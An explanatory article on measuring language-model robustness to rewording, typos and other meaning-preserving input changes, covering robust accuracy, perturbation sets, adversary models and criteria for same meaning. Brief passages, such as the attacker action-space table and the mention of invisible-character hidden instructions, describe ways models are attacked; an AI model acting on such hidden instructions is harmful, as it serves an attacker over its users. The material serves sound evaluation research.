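# Measuring the robustness of language models with meaning-preserving changes to their input

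## What it means for a model to be robust to rewording

A language model is robust to rewording if its answers stay correct when the same question is asked in different words, with different punctuation or with occasional typing mistakes. Most published figures on model performance come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. Each benchmark question has one wording, but users will ask the same question in many others. To measure robustness, a tester puts each question to the model in several forms and checks every answer.

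A small example from Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, shows why robustness to rewording is worth measuring. They gave Llama2-chat, an open model from Meta, a passage about differentiable functions and asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The correct answer is no, which the model gave for only two of six versions of the question. It answered no when the question began with a capital and had no question mark, and when the question was entirely in capitals. It answered yes when the question was in lower case with a question mark, when it had both an initial capital and a question mark, and in both versions that changed the wording.

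Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each and found that the scores of 34 models fell, but their ranking changed little. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) is more reassuring about recent systems. The stronger models coped well with surface changes that kept the meaning, although every model got worse under some kind of perturbation.

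### What the model receives

A change that a reader would not notice can still give the model different input. Before the model runs, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into pieces called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or punctuation. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and replaces each token in the text with its integer ID. The model uses each ID to look up a row of numbers in a table, and all its computation starts from those rows.

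Spaces and capitals affect tokenization, so "Red", "red" and "red" with a space in front can all get different codes. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" look the same on a screen but are different characters to the tokenizer. An error can also change how the tokenizer splits the text around it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). After a spacing error, Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", which breaks up both original words. A model's design doesn't guarantee the same answer for two lists of tokens that mean the same thing, so the model has to learn this from its training text.

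To find out how much the tokenizer matters, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with different tokenizers but the same architecture, training data sources and shared starting point. Each model had about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They tested the models on very easy text completions, such as naming the capital of France, and on versions that native speakers had altered in the ways users alter text. Averaged over all kinds of change, the models lost 24% of the accuracy they had on the originals. Letters in decorative styles did the most damage, with an average loss of 53%. One model lost only 11% on these because its tokenizer converts decorative characters to plain ones before cutting the text, so the loss came largely from the way the tokenizer handled the characters. The percentages will not carry over to a large commercial system, because these models are small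 and the team chose questions that most of them could answer. But industry-scale models did only modestly better on the same test.

### From images to text

Research on harmless-looking inputs that make a model fail took off with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for a tiny change to the pixels that would make it wrong. A person could hardly see the change, yet the network labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set a limit that later work kept, allowing no pixel to change by more than a small amount ε. In their best-known picture ε is 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and a classifier has no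 good reason to respond to differences finer than that. Pixel distance thus became a proxy for visual similarity, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put it in *Position*. Text has no such proxy. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observed in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that an indistinguishable change has no clear counterpart in text, since a reader who compares two wordings of a question can see that they differ. Look-alike letters and invisible characters are exceptions, but they don't reword the question. Counting changed characters does not help much either, because one new digit in a price changes the answer to a sum, while a complete rewording may change nearly every character and leave the answer the same.

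Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguished changes that nobody can detect from changes that anyone can see but that keep the content. Their example of the second kind is a pirated video of a boxing match, cropped to get past an automatic filter. Viewers notice the crop but do not mind it. Rewording a question is also a visible change, so the tester has to say in advance which rewordings keep the content, just as a tester of image models sets a limit, ε, on how much the pixels may change.

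### The definition

Call the question, instruction or text from which the tester starts the original input, $x$. A variant is one changed version of it, and a transformation is a procedure that produces variants, such as swapping a synonym or adding a typo. The perturbation set $B(x)$ contains $x$ itself and all the variants on which the tester requires the model to be correct. Write $c(x') = 1$ if the model's answer to $x'$ is correct and $c(x') = 0$ if it is not. The model is robust at the item $x$ if it is correct for every $x'$ in $B(x)$, that is, if

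$$\min_{x' \in B(x)} c(x') = 1.$$

This is the form in which Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, defined robustness to swapped words. Robust accuracy is the average of the same quantity over the $N$ items of a test:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} c(x').$$

Robust accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right in every version of their wording. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public leaderboard for image classifiers, uses the same measure, but with changes to pixels, which it limits so that the true label should stay the same.

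If $B(x)$ contains only $x$, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Because robust accuracy uses the minimum over $B(x)$, adding variants can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Since $B(x)$ always includes $x$, robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on the original inputs.

Determining $c$ requires a way to grade answers, so measured robustness always depends on the grader. For multiple-choice questions, it is enough to compare a letter with the key. For free-form answers, a rule, a program, a person or another model has to decide whether the reply is correct. Ackerman and colleagues accepted an answer on one of their datasets if it contained the expected string. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had factual answers sorted into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and for mathematics they treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number. Without that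 last rule, a grader would record a failure if a new wording led the model to write 1/4 when the expected answer was 0.25.

The definition also assumes that the model gives the same answer each time it receives the same text. Croce and colleagues kept randomised classifiers off their leaderboard partly because the definition of robust accuracy changes for such classifiers.

### One question in four wordings

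Take this original input and three variants:

- Maya buys 4 notebooks at €3 each and pays with a €20 note. How much change does she get?
- Priya buys 4 notebooks at €3 each and pays with a €20 note. How much change does she get?
- Maya buys 4 notebooks at 3 euros each and pays with a 20-euro note. How much change does she get?
- How much change does Maya get from a €20 note if she buys 4 notebooks at €3 each?

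The correct answer is 8 euros every time. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes 677 pairs of school arithmetic problems made with two transformations, new names and new number formats. A story about Priya does not strictly mean the same as a story about Maya, but the change is answer-preserving because the correct answer and the information needed to reach it stay the same.

Suppose a model correctly answers 8 to the original, to the version with Priya and to the version with "euros" spelled out, but answers 12, the price of the notebooks, when the question comes first. Its scores on the four wordings are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Its average accuracy is 75%, but its minimum score is 0, so the model is not robust on this item.

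A model's average accuracy over a whole test reveals little about its robust accuracy. For example, a model might average 75% on a test that puts each question in four wordings. Its robust accuracy is zero if it misses one wording of every question, but 75% if it misses all four wordings of a quarter of the questions and none of the rest. Real models fall in between. Faghih and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions. It answered 76.3% of the original questions correctly and 73.7% on average over all wordings. Although these averages are close, the grader's verdict varied between wordings on 21% of the questions.

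Robustness also differs from consistency, which requires only that the answers agree with one another. The table shows four ways of answering the notebook question, with the answers in the order of the list above.

| Answers | Original correct | Average accuracy | Consistent | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | yes | 100% | yes | yes |
| 8, 8, 8, 12 | yes | 75% | no | no |
| 12, 8, 8, 8 | no | 75% | no | no |
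| 12, 12, 12, 12 | no | 0% | yes | no |

A model that answers 12 every time is perfectly consistent and always wrong. The results of Lunardi and colleagues include something close to this. Four of the weakest models have the same scores as one another, to two decimal places, on each of the six benchmarks. The scores lie between 22% and 27%, about what guessing among four options would give. This pattern would be expected if the models all picked the same option number for every question, in which case rewording a question would never change their answers.

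Ackerman and colleagues use "robust" less strictly, to mean that a model's score changes little between the original wording and its variants. They say that a model can be robust and still perform poorly. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Flan-T5-XXL got 13% right in both the original wording and the variants, and its scores were among the least sensitive to wording. Llama3-Instruct (70B) got 37% and 33%, and was among the most sensitive. By their measure Flan-T5-XXL is more robust, although Llama3-Instruct answered more than twice as many questions correctly. This is partly because a model that is nearly always wrong has few correct answers to lose. It is useful to know how sensitive a model is to wording, but minimising that sensitivity is the wrong goal for someone who needs correct answers.

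### How the choice of set shapes the result

Robustness is defined over $B(x)$, so a robustness figure can be interpreted only if we know what $B(x)$ contains. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both since succeeded by stronger models, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change, they recorded how far accuracy fell under the most damaging transformation. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points to paraphrases and 6.5 points to word-level changes such as typos and misplaced spaces. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to a minimum, lost 5.7 and 9.3. A test using only paraphrases would have found Claude Opus 4.5 almost perfectly stable. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which Romanou and colleagues suggest may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

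The number of rewordings tested matters as well as their kind, and testing too few makes a model look more robust than it is. Suppose that each wording of a question has a 5% chance of causing an error, independently of the others. The model would then answer 95% of questions correctly with one wording, but only 77% correctly under all of five wordings and 36% under all of twenty. Real failures cluster on hard questions, so the actual decline is more gradual. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports this effect. Many questions that models had answered correctly in their original wording produced errors under at least one of five paraphrases. Larger models generally did better against a single paraphrase but still failed noticeably often against the worst of five.

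If a tester tries only some of the variants in a large set, an item that passes may still fail on an untried variant, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) makes this point for images, where a stronger search finds more errors and lowers the bound.

The opposite mistake is to include variants that change the question. Suppose the notebook problem is reworded as "Maya buys 4 notebooks for €3 and pays with a €20 note." Most readers would now take €3 as the price of all four, which makes the correct change €17. A model that answers 17 has interpreted the sentence correctly, but it is marked wrong if the answer key still lists 8. Because the item's score is the minimum across its variants, the model then fails the whole item.

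In published work, rewordings that change the meaning have made models look more fragile than they are. Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler, a program that swaps words for supposed synonyms until a classifier fails. In one film review, it changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" and counted the classifier's switch from positive to negative as a success. When the team tightened the program's checks on meaning and grammar to match human judgement, its success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. Stricter checks also reject some good variants, so not all of the drop came from removing bad ones. The classifiers were small models of the BERT generation, but such faulty variants would mislead someone testing any model.

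A larger set of paraphrases is more likely to include one that changes the meaning. Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases with two automatic checks, then asked people whether about 1,250 pairs of questions asked the same thing. People agreed that they did for 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset. If the remaining 2% to 8% were real changes of meaning, scattered at random, then about a tenth to a third of all sets of five paraphrases would contain at least one. Many of these changes leave the correct answer the same, and Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions after a stricter check with several judges.

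## Deciding who changes the input and which part may change

The tester has to decide whose rewording the variants in a perturbation set represent. A spammer looks for a filter's weak spots by rewriting a blocked message until a version gets through. Someone typing a question into a chatbot doesn't know which wordings the model handles badly, and uses them only as often as they normally come up.

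### An adversary or an ordinary user

Against an adversary, the score for an item is the minimum over $B(x)$, because one failure is all the adversary needs. For ordinary users it is an average, weighted by how common each wording is:

$$\sum_{x' \in B(x)} p(x' \mid x)\, c(x'),$$

where $p(x' \mid x)$ is the share of users who would put the question $x$ in the form $x'$. Take the model that got the notebook problem wrong in one wording out of four. Its score against an adversary is 0. But if only one user in a hundred words the problem that way, 99% of users get the right answer. The earlier figure of 75% assumed that all four wordings were equally common. A tester who doesn't know the real frequencies has to make some assumption of this kind.

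An average is also much easier to measure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that a few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate an average but not a worst case. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. They also argue for measuring the worst case even when nobody is attacking, because if a determined adversary cannot make the system fail, accidents probably won't either.

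According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), the EU AI Act covers resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in Article 15(4) and deliberate attacks separately in Article 15(5).

Tests of ordinary variation imitate differences that occur in what people write. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) altered French inputs by dropping apostrophes and accents and by simulating slips to neighbouring keys on the French keyboard layout. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) varied the gender, style and format of patient descriptions, then put the same treatment questions to models and clinicians. When the clinical content stayed the same, changes in gender and style affected the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'.

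Some studies use an adversary's methods to learn about ordinary users. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted seven attack methods to find harmful typos, synonyms and other changes. Their stated aim was to simulate mistakes that users make naturally. But a search that keeps the most damaging typos will overstate the harm typos do to an average user, even though each typo may be plausible. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) complained that most work on adversarial text mixes security with other purposes, such as evaluation. They want security research to use security tasks and the goals of real attackers.

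### What an attacker may send

Gilmer and colleagues list five "action spaces", or ranges of inputs open to an attacker. They list undetectable changes and content-preserving changes as separate spaces. The examples below apply the list to text.

| Action space | What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given original with changes that nobody can detect | A banned message with a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a" |
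| Content-preserving perturbation | A given original with any changes that keep its content | A pirated novel, reworded in places to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Posts on any subject from a bot account that has to pass as human |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries certain content | Any email that advertises a particular online pharmacy |
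| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Gibberish that makes a shop's chatbot give out a discount code |

For indistinguishable and content-preserving perturbations, the attacker has to start from a given original $x$, so there is a set $B(x)$ around it and the tester can compute robust accuracy. In the other three cases, the attacker can write a text from scratch. The tester then has a single set of permitted texts for the whole task and wants to know whether any of them produces the result the attacker wants.

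Spammers can fall into either category. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguished a spammer who wants to get one particular message through from one who will settle for any spam message. The first makes content-preserving changes, while the second has only a content constraint.

An attacker who can choose the starting input may not need to reword anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets the input wrong. Suppose a spam filter catches 99% of spam, and no rewording gets a caught message through. Its robust accuracy is 99%, but a spammer who sends 300 unrelated adverts still has about a 95% chance of getting at least one into an inbox, if the filter's misses are independent.

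### Whether anyone needs invisible changes

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make indistinguishable changes, and as of July 2018 they had found no compelling example. They describe a pirated pay-per-view boxing match whose viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate an added border or even a film of somebody's television screen. Morris and colleagues describe a similar case for text, an illegally distributed PDF whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't care as long as the meaning survives.

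Subtlety can still help an attacker, for example by delaying detection, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different input. Instructions hidden in a document in invisible characters are perhaps a better example of an attack that needs subtlety, since they may depend on the reader not noticing them. Tran (2026) includes such instructions for defensive testing in *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 text changes from IBM, but marks them as out of scope for robustness tests because they add something to the task. Look-alike letters are in scope because a real user could produce them and the text still reads the same.

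Researchers usually reply that small, restricted sets of changes are useful even if no attacker would respect their limits. Carlini and colleagues accept that tiny pixel changes are a poor match for real threats, but argue that the limits are precise enough to support careful work and that a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. If the larger set contains the smaller one, that failure is certain, because adding variants can never raise the model's lowest score.

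Gilmer and colleagues also see uses outside security. An input close enough to a labelled example can safely take the same label, so testers get new cases without new labelling. In a reworded benchmark, each valid variant is an extra test question with a known answer, which is useful even when there is no attacker. A good score on a small set of allowed changes is much weaker evidence about larger sets. The best defences against small pixel changes had in effect trained on the measure itself, and the gains did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

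### Which part of the prompt may vary

A prompt, the whole text that the model receives, usually has several parts. *PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) separates the instruction, the format (such as the labels "Q:" and "A:"), the worked examples and the content of each item. A prompt may also include answer options or a document that the question is about. Different people often supply these parts. A developer writes the instruction, a user types the question, and the document may come from a stranger's website. The choice of whose variation to test therefore largely determines which part may change.

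Changing one part of the input at a time lets the tester see which part caused a difference in the answers. Habba and colleagues did this for two models on three benchmarks. Changing the worked examples made Llama-3.3-70B's scores vary widely on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but had almost no effect on the other two benchmarks. Changing the format hardly affected GPT-4o-mini's scores on GPQA-Diamond but had more effect on SQuAD, a reading test. So if changing a part has little effect on one benchmark, a tester can't assume the same for another.

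Each part brings its own difficulties:

- **The question.** The rest of the prompt should normally stay as it was. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) put typos only into the text of school mathematics problems and left the answer-format markers alone. In programming tasks it confined them to the written description of what the code should do. A typo in a function's name could make correct code fail its tests.
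- **The answer options.** All of them need the same treatment. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that paraphrasing only the correct option inflated scores by 5 to 9 points.
- **The worked examples.** Reordering them keeps the information the same, while replacing them does not. In *Order Matters* (2025), reordering moved the accuracy of GPT-5 Nano by 2.3 points (one standard deviation), and choosing different examples moved it by 2.0. Even the character that separates one example from the next can matter: *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of up to 30 points.
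- **The surrounding context.** Added text must not change the answer or give it away. "Maya's brother is waiting outside" is safe in the notebook problem, but "Maya has a voucher for €2" is not.

### Rewording one instruction or every question

Many benchmarks put the same instruction in front of every item, for example "Answer the following question". Rewording that instruction changes the whole test at once, whereas rewording a question affects one item. Write $c(P, x) = 1$ if the model is correct when it receives the instruction $P$ followed by the item $x$. The worst result from rewording the instruction is

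$$\min_{P' \in B(P)} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(P', x_i),$$

and the worst result from rewording each question separately is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} c(P, x').$$

In the first formula, the adversary must choose one wording to lower accuracy across the whole test, while in the second it can choose a different wording for every item. Zhu and colleagues' attack follows the first formula but uses a measure of the model's total error instead of accuracy.

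Even when only the instruction varies, it matters whether the minimum or the average is taken first. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with each of two instructions, but misses a different 20 each time. Averaging over the questions first and then taking the minimum gives 80%. Taking the minimum for each question first gives 60%, because the model is right under both instructions on only 60 questions. *ProSA* (2024) warns that a model can look robust over a whole dataset in this way while its results on single items change. Tran saw the same effect with changes to questions. Swapping easily confused words barely changed each model's accuracy, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers.

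Rewording a shared instruction can also change which model ranks first. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instruction given to a model that grades other models' answers. Rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts when the judge graded correctness on SQuAD v2, but never changed on MTBench, a test of dialogue. A developer can try several instructions and keep a good one, but can't choose how users will phrase their questions.

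Outside benchmarks, prompts may not share an instruction that can be varied. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, observe that real users often combine the task and its details in a single request, such as one to help a customer who has been unable to sign in for four days. Their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, therefore rewords whole requests.

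### What the adversary knows

An adversary's knowledge of the model affects which variants in the set the adversary will find, but not which variants the set contains. An adversary with white-box access can see the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a tester should specify: whether the adversary knows the architecture, the weights (the model's learned numbers), the training method, the training data and any randomness, and whether the adversary may query the model and what kind of output comes back.

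Query access matters a great deal for changes in wording, because a wording that hurts one model's performance may not hurt another's. Cao and colleagues compared eleven wordings of each request. The same wording was the worst for all three Llama 2 models on only 2% of requests, when chance would give about 1%. The same wording was almost never the worst for all seven models they tested.

Unequal access can also distort a comparison between models. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, performance fell by an average of 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. But searching for prompts that lowered GPT-4's performance cost too much, so the team reused prompts it had found by attacking ChatGPT. Some of GPT-4's apparent advantage may come from this reuse.

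An adversary who knows nothing about the model and cannot query it is closer to an ordinary user. Gilmer and colleagues note that any procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from that distribution and train on them.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the adversary knows how the system works, except for small, replaceable secrets such as a random number. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. A model that withstands a white-box adversary also withstands a black-box one, but not the other way round. The assumption can be too pessimistic for a particular service. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a social network that bans people the first time they try to upload a prohibited picture, which leaves them few chances to experiment.

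### Two specifications

For a spam filter and an exam-style benchmark, the choices might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Spam filter | Exam-style benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Whose variation | A spammer who looks for a message that gets through | Ordinary users who phrase or type a question differently |
| Starting point | None: any email that advertises the pharmacy will do | Each question in the benchmark |
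| What must survive | A readable offer and a working link | The correct answer and the information needed to reach it |
| What may vary | The subject line and the whole message | The wording and spelling of the question |
| What stays fixed | The filter, its instruction and its settings | The instruction, worked examples, answer options, their order and the key |
| Knowledge of the model | The general design of the filter, plus 1,000 test emails to the spammer's own accounts | None: the tester writes the variants in advance and uses the same ones for every model |
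| Result to report | The share of advertising campaigns that get at least one email through | Average accuracy over the variants, with robust accuracy beside it |

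## Deciding what counts as the same meaning

After choosing whose rewording to imitate, a tester decides which rewordings to allow. "It has to mean the same" is too vague to use as a rule. There are at least five ways to make it exact, and a change can satisfy one but violate another.

### Five criteria

As before, $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is a variant. $O(x)$ is the correct output for $x$, which may be a category, an answer or a translation.

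- **Same truth conditions.** $x$ and $x'$ are true in exactly the same situations. Questions are not true or false, so two questions meet this criterion if they have the same correct answer in every situation.
- **Mutual entailment.** A reader who accepts $x$ would conclude that $x'$ is true, and the other way round. In strict logic this is the same as having the same truth conditions. But readers also use common sense, so they accept some pairs that a logician would reject.
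- **Same label.** The task sorts texts into categories, and $x$ and $x'$ belong in the same one: $O(x') = O(x)$.
- **Same correct answer, with nothing needed removed.** The answer in the key is still right, and $x'$ still contains what a reader needs to reach it. Romanou and colleagues use this criterion.
- **Same expected output up to the change made.** The tester knows how a change to the input should affect the output. If $T$ is the change to the input and $T^*$ the matching change to the output, then $O(T(x)) = T^*(O(x))$. For example, if Maya becomes Priya in a text for translation, the name should change in the translation too, and nothing else should.

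The fourth criterion needs its second half because deleting text doesn't alter the answer key. If the words "at €3 each" are deleted from the notebook problem, the answer in the key is still 8 euros, but nobody could work it out. Models sometimes pass such items anyway. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) deleted most of the text from 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The models' code still passed the original tests about 85% of the time when the function kept its descriptive name, and about 65% of the time when it was given a neutral one. The models had probably recognised well-known problems rather than coped with a change of wording.

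### Six hard cases

The table applies the five criteria to six changes. The last column gives the output a tester would have to expect under the fifth criterion.

| Change and task | Same truth conditions? | Mutual entailment? | Same label? | Same answer, nothing removed? | Expected output for the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why do you weep?" → "Wherefore do you weep?" Is this modern or Early Modern English? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Early Modern |
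| "A superb film" → "A good film". Positive or negative? | No | One way only | Yes | Yes | Positive, but no more strongly than before |
| "The food is good" → "The food is not bad". Positive or negative? | No | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Positive, perhaps less strongly |
| "Maya told Priya that Priya had won" → "Maya told Priya that she had won". Who won? | Only on one reading | Only on one reading | Judges may disagree | No | It is unclear |
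| "What is a normal resting heart rate?" → "I'm a nurse. What is a normal resting heart rate?" | For the question, yes, but the text adds a claim | One way only | Yes | Yes | The same range, perhaps in more technical terms |
| "The shop is now open" → "The shop is not open". Is the shop open? | No | No | No | No | No |

Morris and colleagues describe a case where replacing a word with a synonym changes the correct label, because the task is to classify text by the age of its English.

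Whether a weaker synonym counts as having the same meaning depends on how fine the labels are. "Superb" and "good" are both positive, but on a five-star scale they might be a star apart.

Two negatives cancel out completely only when there is no middle ground. "Not unmarried" means married, but "not bad" can mean average. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore accept either positive or neutral as the sentiment of "The food is not poor". Removing a negation can make the opinion stronger, as *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) points out. Such rewordings are hard to judge, but it would be a mistake to leave them out of a test for that reason. *PSF-Med* (2026) put reworded questions about medical images to several models, and the rewordings that shifted between presence and absence without changing the meaning flipped the most answers.

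An ambiguous pronoun is easy to miss if judges have to choose which of two people it refers to. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) let judges answer "Not sure" and discarded the edited texts that received this answer.

A change of tone alone, such as "kid" for "child", rarely affects the answer to a factual question. A persona, such as a user who says they are a nurse, adds information. This makes no difference to a multiple-choice question about heart rates, but a good reply to an open question about medication might well include more detail for a nurse.

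Morris and colleagues say that misspellings keep the meaning as long as readers can correct them. A typo that produces another real word may or may not pass this test. Any reader will see that "from" should be "form" in "Please send me the from", but nobody can tell that "The shop is not open" was meant to be "The shop is now open". Strict truth conditions are a poor criterion for typos, because a strict judge would reject "Please send me the from" for having no clear literal meaning, even though readers can correct it.

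### Same meaning or same answer

Two inputs can mean the same thing and still have different correct answers. "Wherefore" is one example, and others arise whenever the task is about the words themselves, such as counting letters, rating formality or repeating a sentence exactly.

The right answer can stay the same even when the meaning of the input changes. Ribeiro and colleagues took a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba and changed the country to Canada. The two tweets make different requests, but the sentiment is the same. Such swaps can sometimes change the right answer, though. *Decodability Is Not Validity* used a model to compare online comments before and after swapping the group they named. The model rated the toxicity as changed in about half of the swaps in one direction.

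For a benchmark with an answer key, the fourth criterion is usually the best choice, because the model is graded against the key. A tester who insisted on semantic equivalence would throw away the useful Priya variant and keep "wherefore" in a test where it makes the key wrong. The fifth criterion allows even more variants, but the tester has to work out a new expected output for each. *PSF-Med* excluded rewordings that reverse the correct answer, such as "Is there X?" to "Is X absent?". Under the fifth criterion, a tester could keep them and swap yes and no in the key.

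### Translation, where the output may have to change

Translation has no label to hold fixed. If an edit turns "he's very friendly" into "he's very hostile", a good translation has to change too. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, therefore looked for edits that keep the meaning of the source sentence but destroy the meaning of its translation, and scored each edit on both.

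Let $s_{src}(x, x')$ be the similarity between the original sentence and the variant, from 0 to 1. Let $y$ be a reference translation of the original, $y_M$ the model's translation of $x$, and $y'_M$ its translation of $x'$. A second score, $s_{tgt}$, measures how close a translation is to the reference. The relative loss in the output is

$$d_{tgt} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_{tgt}(y, y_M) - s_{tgt}(y, y'_M)}{s_{tgt}(y, y_M)}\right).$$

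An edit succeeds if

$$s_{src}(x, x') + d_{tgt} > 1,$$

which is the same as $d_{tgt} > 1 - s_{src}(x, x')$. In other words, the translation has lost more than the source sentence has. Suppose the translation loses 40% of its score. If the source similarity is 0.9, the sum is 1.3 and the model is at fault. If the source similarity is only 0.6, the sum is 1.0, and the change in the input is enough to explain the loss.

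Adding the source score changed which edits looked most effective. Michel and colleagues attacked translation models of the time by changing three words in each sentence. One method could use any replacement word, and turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into "construisant faire cela ?", which begins with the French for "building". Another only swapped letters, as in "Puorquoi". On one French-to-English model, free replacement lowered the translation score by 25.6% and letter swaps lowered it by 23.6%. But source similarity was 0.74 with free replacement and 0.87 with letter swaps, so adding it to the fraction of the score lost gives 1.00 for free replacement and 1.10 for letter swaps. Letter swapping was the only method whose average sum was consistently above 1.

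The sum is only as reliable as the similarity scores, which here came from counting shared sequences of characters. In one of the published examples, typos in "C'était en Juillet 1969" made the model leave July out of its translation, yet the computed loss was zero. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both parts and using the sum only where a single number is needed. That seems right, since the sum also assumes that a point of source similarity counts the same as a point of translation loss.

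### What word swaps leave out

A tester can choose a sensible criterion and still build a perturbation set that misses some paraphrases and includes sentences that mean something else. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) argue in *The King is Naked* that most robustness research on text had made this mistake. Swapping single words in "the movie was good" produces "the film was nice" but not "an enjoyable thriller". It can also produce "the movie was bad", because programs often choose replacements with similar vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), and words that appear in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad", can have similar vectors.

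La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose starting from a linguistic rule instead, such as one that negates a sentence. The rule turns a text into a set of new texts $S'$, and an ideal judge removes any that no longer fit the task. If $p$ is the model's performance on the task and $p'$ its performance on the new texts, the model is semantically robust to the rule, with tolerance $\tau$, when

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim S'}[p'] \ge p - \tau.$$

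The rule may reverse the label, as when "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was not good". The definition uses an average, so a model can meet it and still fail on some of the texts, whereas under robust accuracy it could not.

They tested the idea on small networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The ordinary networks got about 90% of a standard test right, but the simplest kind got only 40% of plain negations right, which is worse than guessing. Networks trained to withstand small shifts in the word vectors were mostly no better. On reviews with mixed feelings, this training lowered the accuracy of the simplest networks from 47% to below 30%. The main exception was another kind of network, which improved on negation from 38% to about 50%. Networks with some 40,000 parameters are weak evidence about current language models, but the experiment supports the narrower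 claim that a network can resist word swaps without resisting anything else.

### Keeping the old answer when the meaning has changed

So far we have considered models that change their answer when they shouldn't. A model can also make the opposite error and keep its answer $f(x)$ when the correct answer has changed, so that $f(x') = f(x)$ although $O(x') \neq O(x)$. A test made only of answer-preserving variants can't detect this error, so a model that ignores half of each question may do very well on such a test.

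Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, tested for this error on ten datasets. Experts made small edits to test items that usually changed the correct answer. One item was about the order of events in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set $C(x)$, and a model is consistent on the set if it gets all of them right:

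$$\min_{(x', y') \in C(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y'] = 1,$$

where $y'$ is the correct answer to $x'$ and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as robustness at an item, except that each version has its own correct answer.

On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a leading model of the time scored 79.9 on the original items and 54.2 on the edited ones. It was consistent on only 39% of the sets. The edited items were not much harder for people. When the researchers tested themselves on four datasets, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. A low score on contrast sets therefore shows a real weakness, but a high score is less conclusive, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

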